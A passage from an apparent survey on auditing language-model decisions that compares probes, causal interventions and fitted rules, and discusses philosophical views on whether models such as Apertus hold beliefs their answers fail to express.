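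| Probe | Do the activations contain this information? | Activations | Labelled examples | One property at a time | Test on new examples, and compare with a classifier that sees only the text |
| Causal intervention | Does the output depend on this part of the activations? | Ability to change activations | Proposing an algorithm, locating its parts, and several runs per case | Tasks for which someone can propose an algorithm | Compare the output after a swap with the predicted one |
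| Trained forecaster | How stable is this answer, and which parts of the prompt affect it? | Records of many runs, preferably also the weights | Many repeated runs and up to a day on four large GPUs | Data similar to the training data | Run the system again |

A fitted rule takes the least work to build and is the easiest to check, so it makes sense to start with one and then examine activations to answer a specific question that the rule leaves open. Suppose the rule shows that the system ignores job stability in applicants' letters. A probe could then show whether the model's activations contain that information, which might help the bank decide whether to reword the prompt or add a separate line for job stability to the form.

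### Does a fitted rule explain a decision?

Suppose the auditor's rule predicts 90% of the bank's decisions. Can she tell a rejected applicant that the system turned him down because of his low savings?

Wang's distinction between predicting and explaining implies that a rule's accuracy isn't enough to explain a decision. The evidence has to suit the kind of explanation, which may concern the information the decision-maker used, the rule it applied or the process it went through.

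Wang adds that finding a representation of losses inside a language model doesn't show that the person whose choices it predicts was weighing losses. That objection doesn't apply when the language model makes the decisions itself, because its activations are then part of the process the auditor wants to explain.

The auditor needs only the kind of edit used in the removal tests, and no activations, to show that the system used the applicant's savings. Showing that the system adds up weighted cues is harder, because she would need evidence about the process, and Hoffman's two formulas show why decisions alone can't provide it. An interchange intervention might provide that evidence if someone could locate a running total in the activations and show that changing it changes the decision as predicted.

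Some researchers care less about this distinction. Wang describes the view that an accurate but opaque model can be more useful than a less accurate theory, and accepts it as long as its supporters claim only to make predictions. Another objection is that people's explanations of their own choices are also unreliable, so it may be unfair to hold language models to a higher standard. Wang replies that psychologists already treat such explanations as data that need checking.

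Freedman and Toni draw a different challenge from the philosophy of belief. They use Eric Schwitzgebel's view that whether a system believes something depends on stable patterns in its behaviour and related dispositions, whatever its internal architecture. On this view, if a model consistently favours effective drugs in new cases, we can say that it prioritises efficacy without finding anything further inside it.

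Freedman and Toni say their models have "superficial beliefs", because the models' choices are systematic enough to predict but their stated reasons only partly match the fitted weights. They describe the fitted rule as a reconstruction of the model's priorities, not as ground truth. They also cite a stricter standard from Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), who require a belief to be accurate, coherent, uniform and used by the system.

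Much of this disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. A well-tested rule can support the claim that the system gives savings a high priority, because that claim describes a pattern. To show that low savings caused a particular rejection, the auditor has to change the savings and rerun the application. The behavioural view also requires the pattern to be stable. Grok's approvals of the German applicants depended so heavily on one added instruction that an account of its priorities based on the original prompt would be incomplete.

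The views do conflict over the negated statements. Before post-training, Apertus's activations contained enough information to separate true statements from false ones perfectly, but its answers usually favoured the false one. Someone who judges belief by behaviour would say the model didn't believe that Bokaro is not in China, while someone who looks for beliefs in the activations might say it did but failed to express it. Both would predict the same answers, so a forecaster doesn't have to choose between them. A developer who wants to correct the answers needs to know whether the model lacks the information or uses it incorrectly. In Apertus, the correction came mostly from a change in how the model used the statement.
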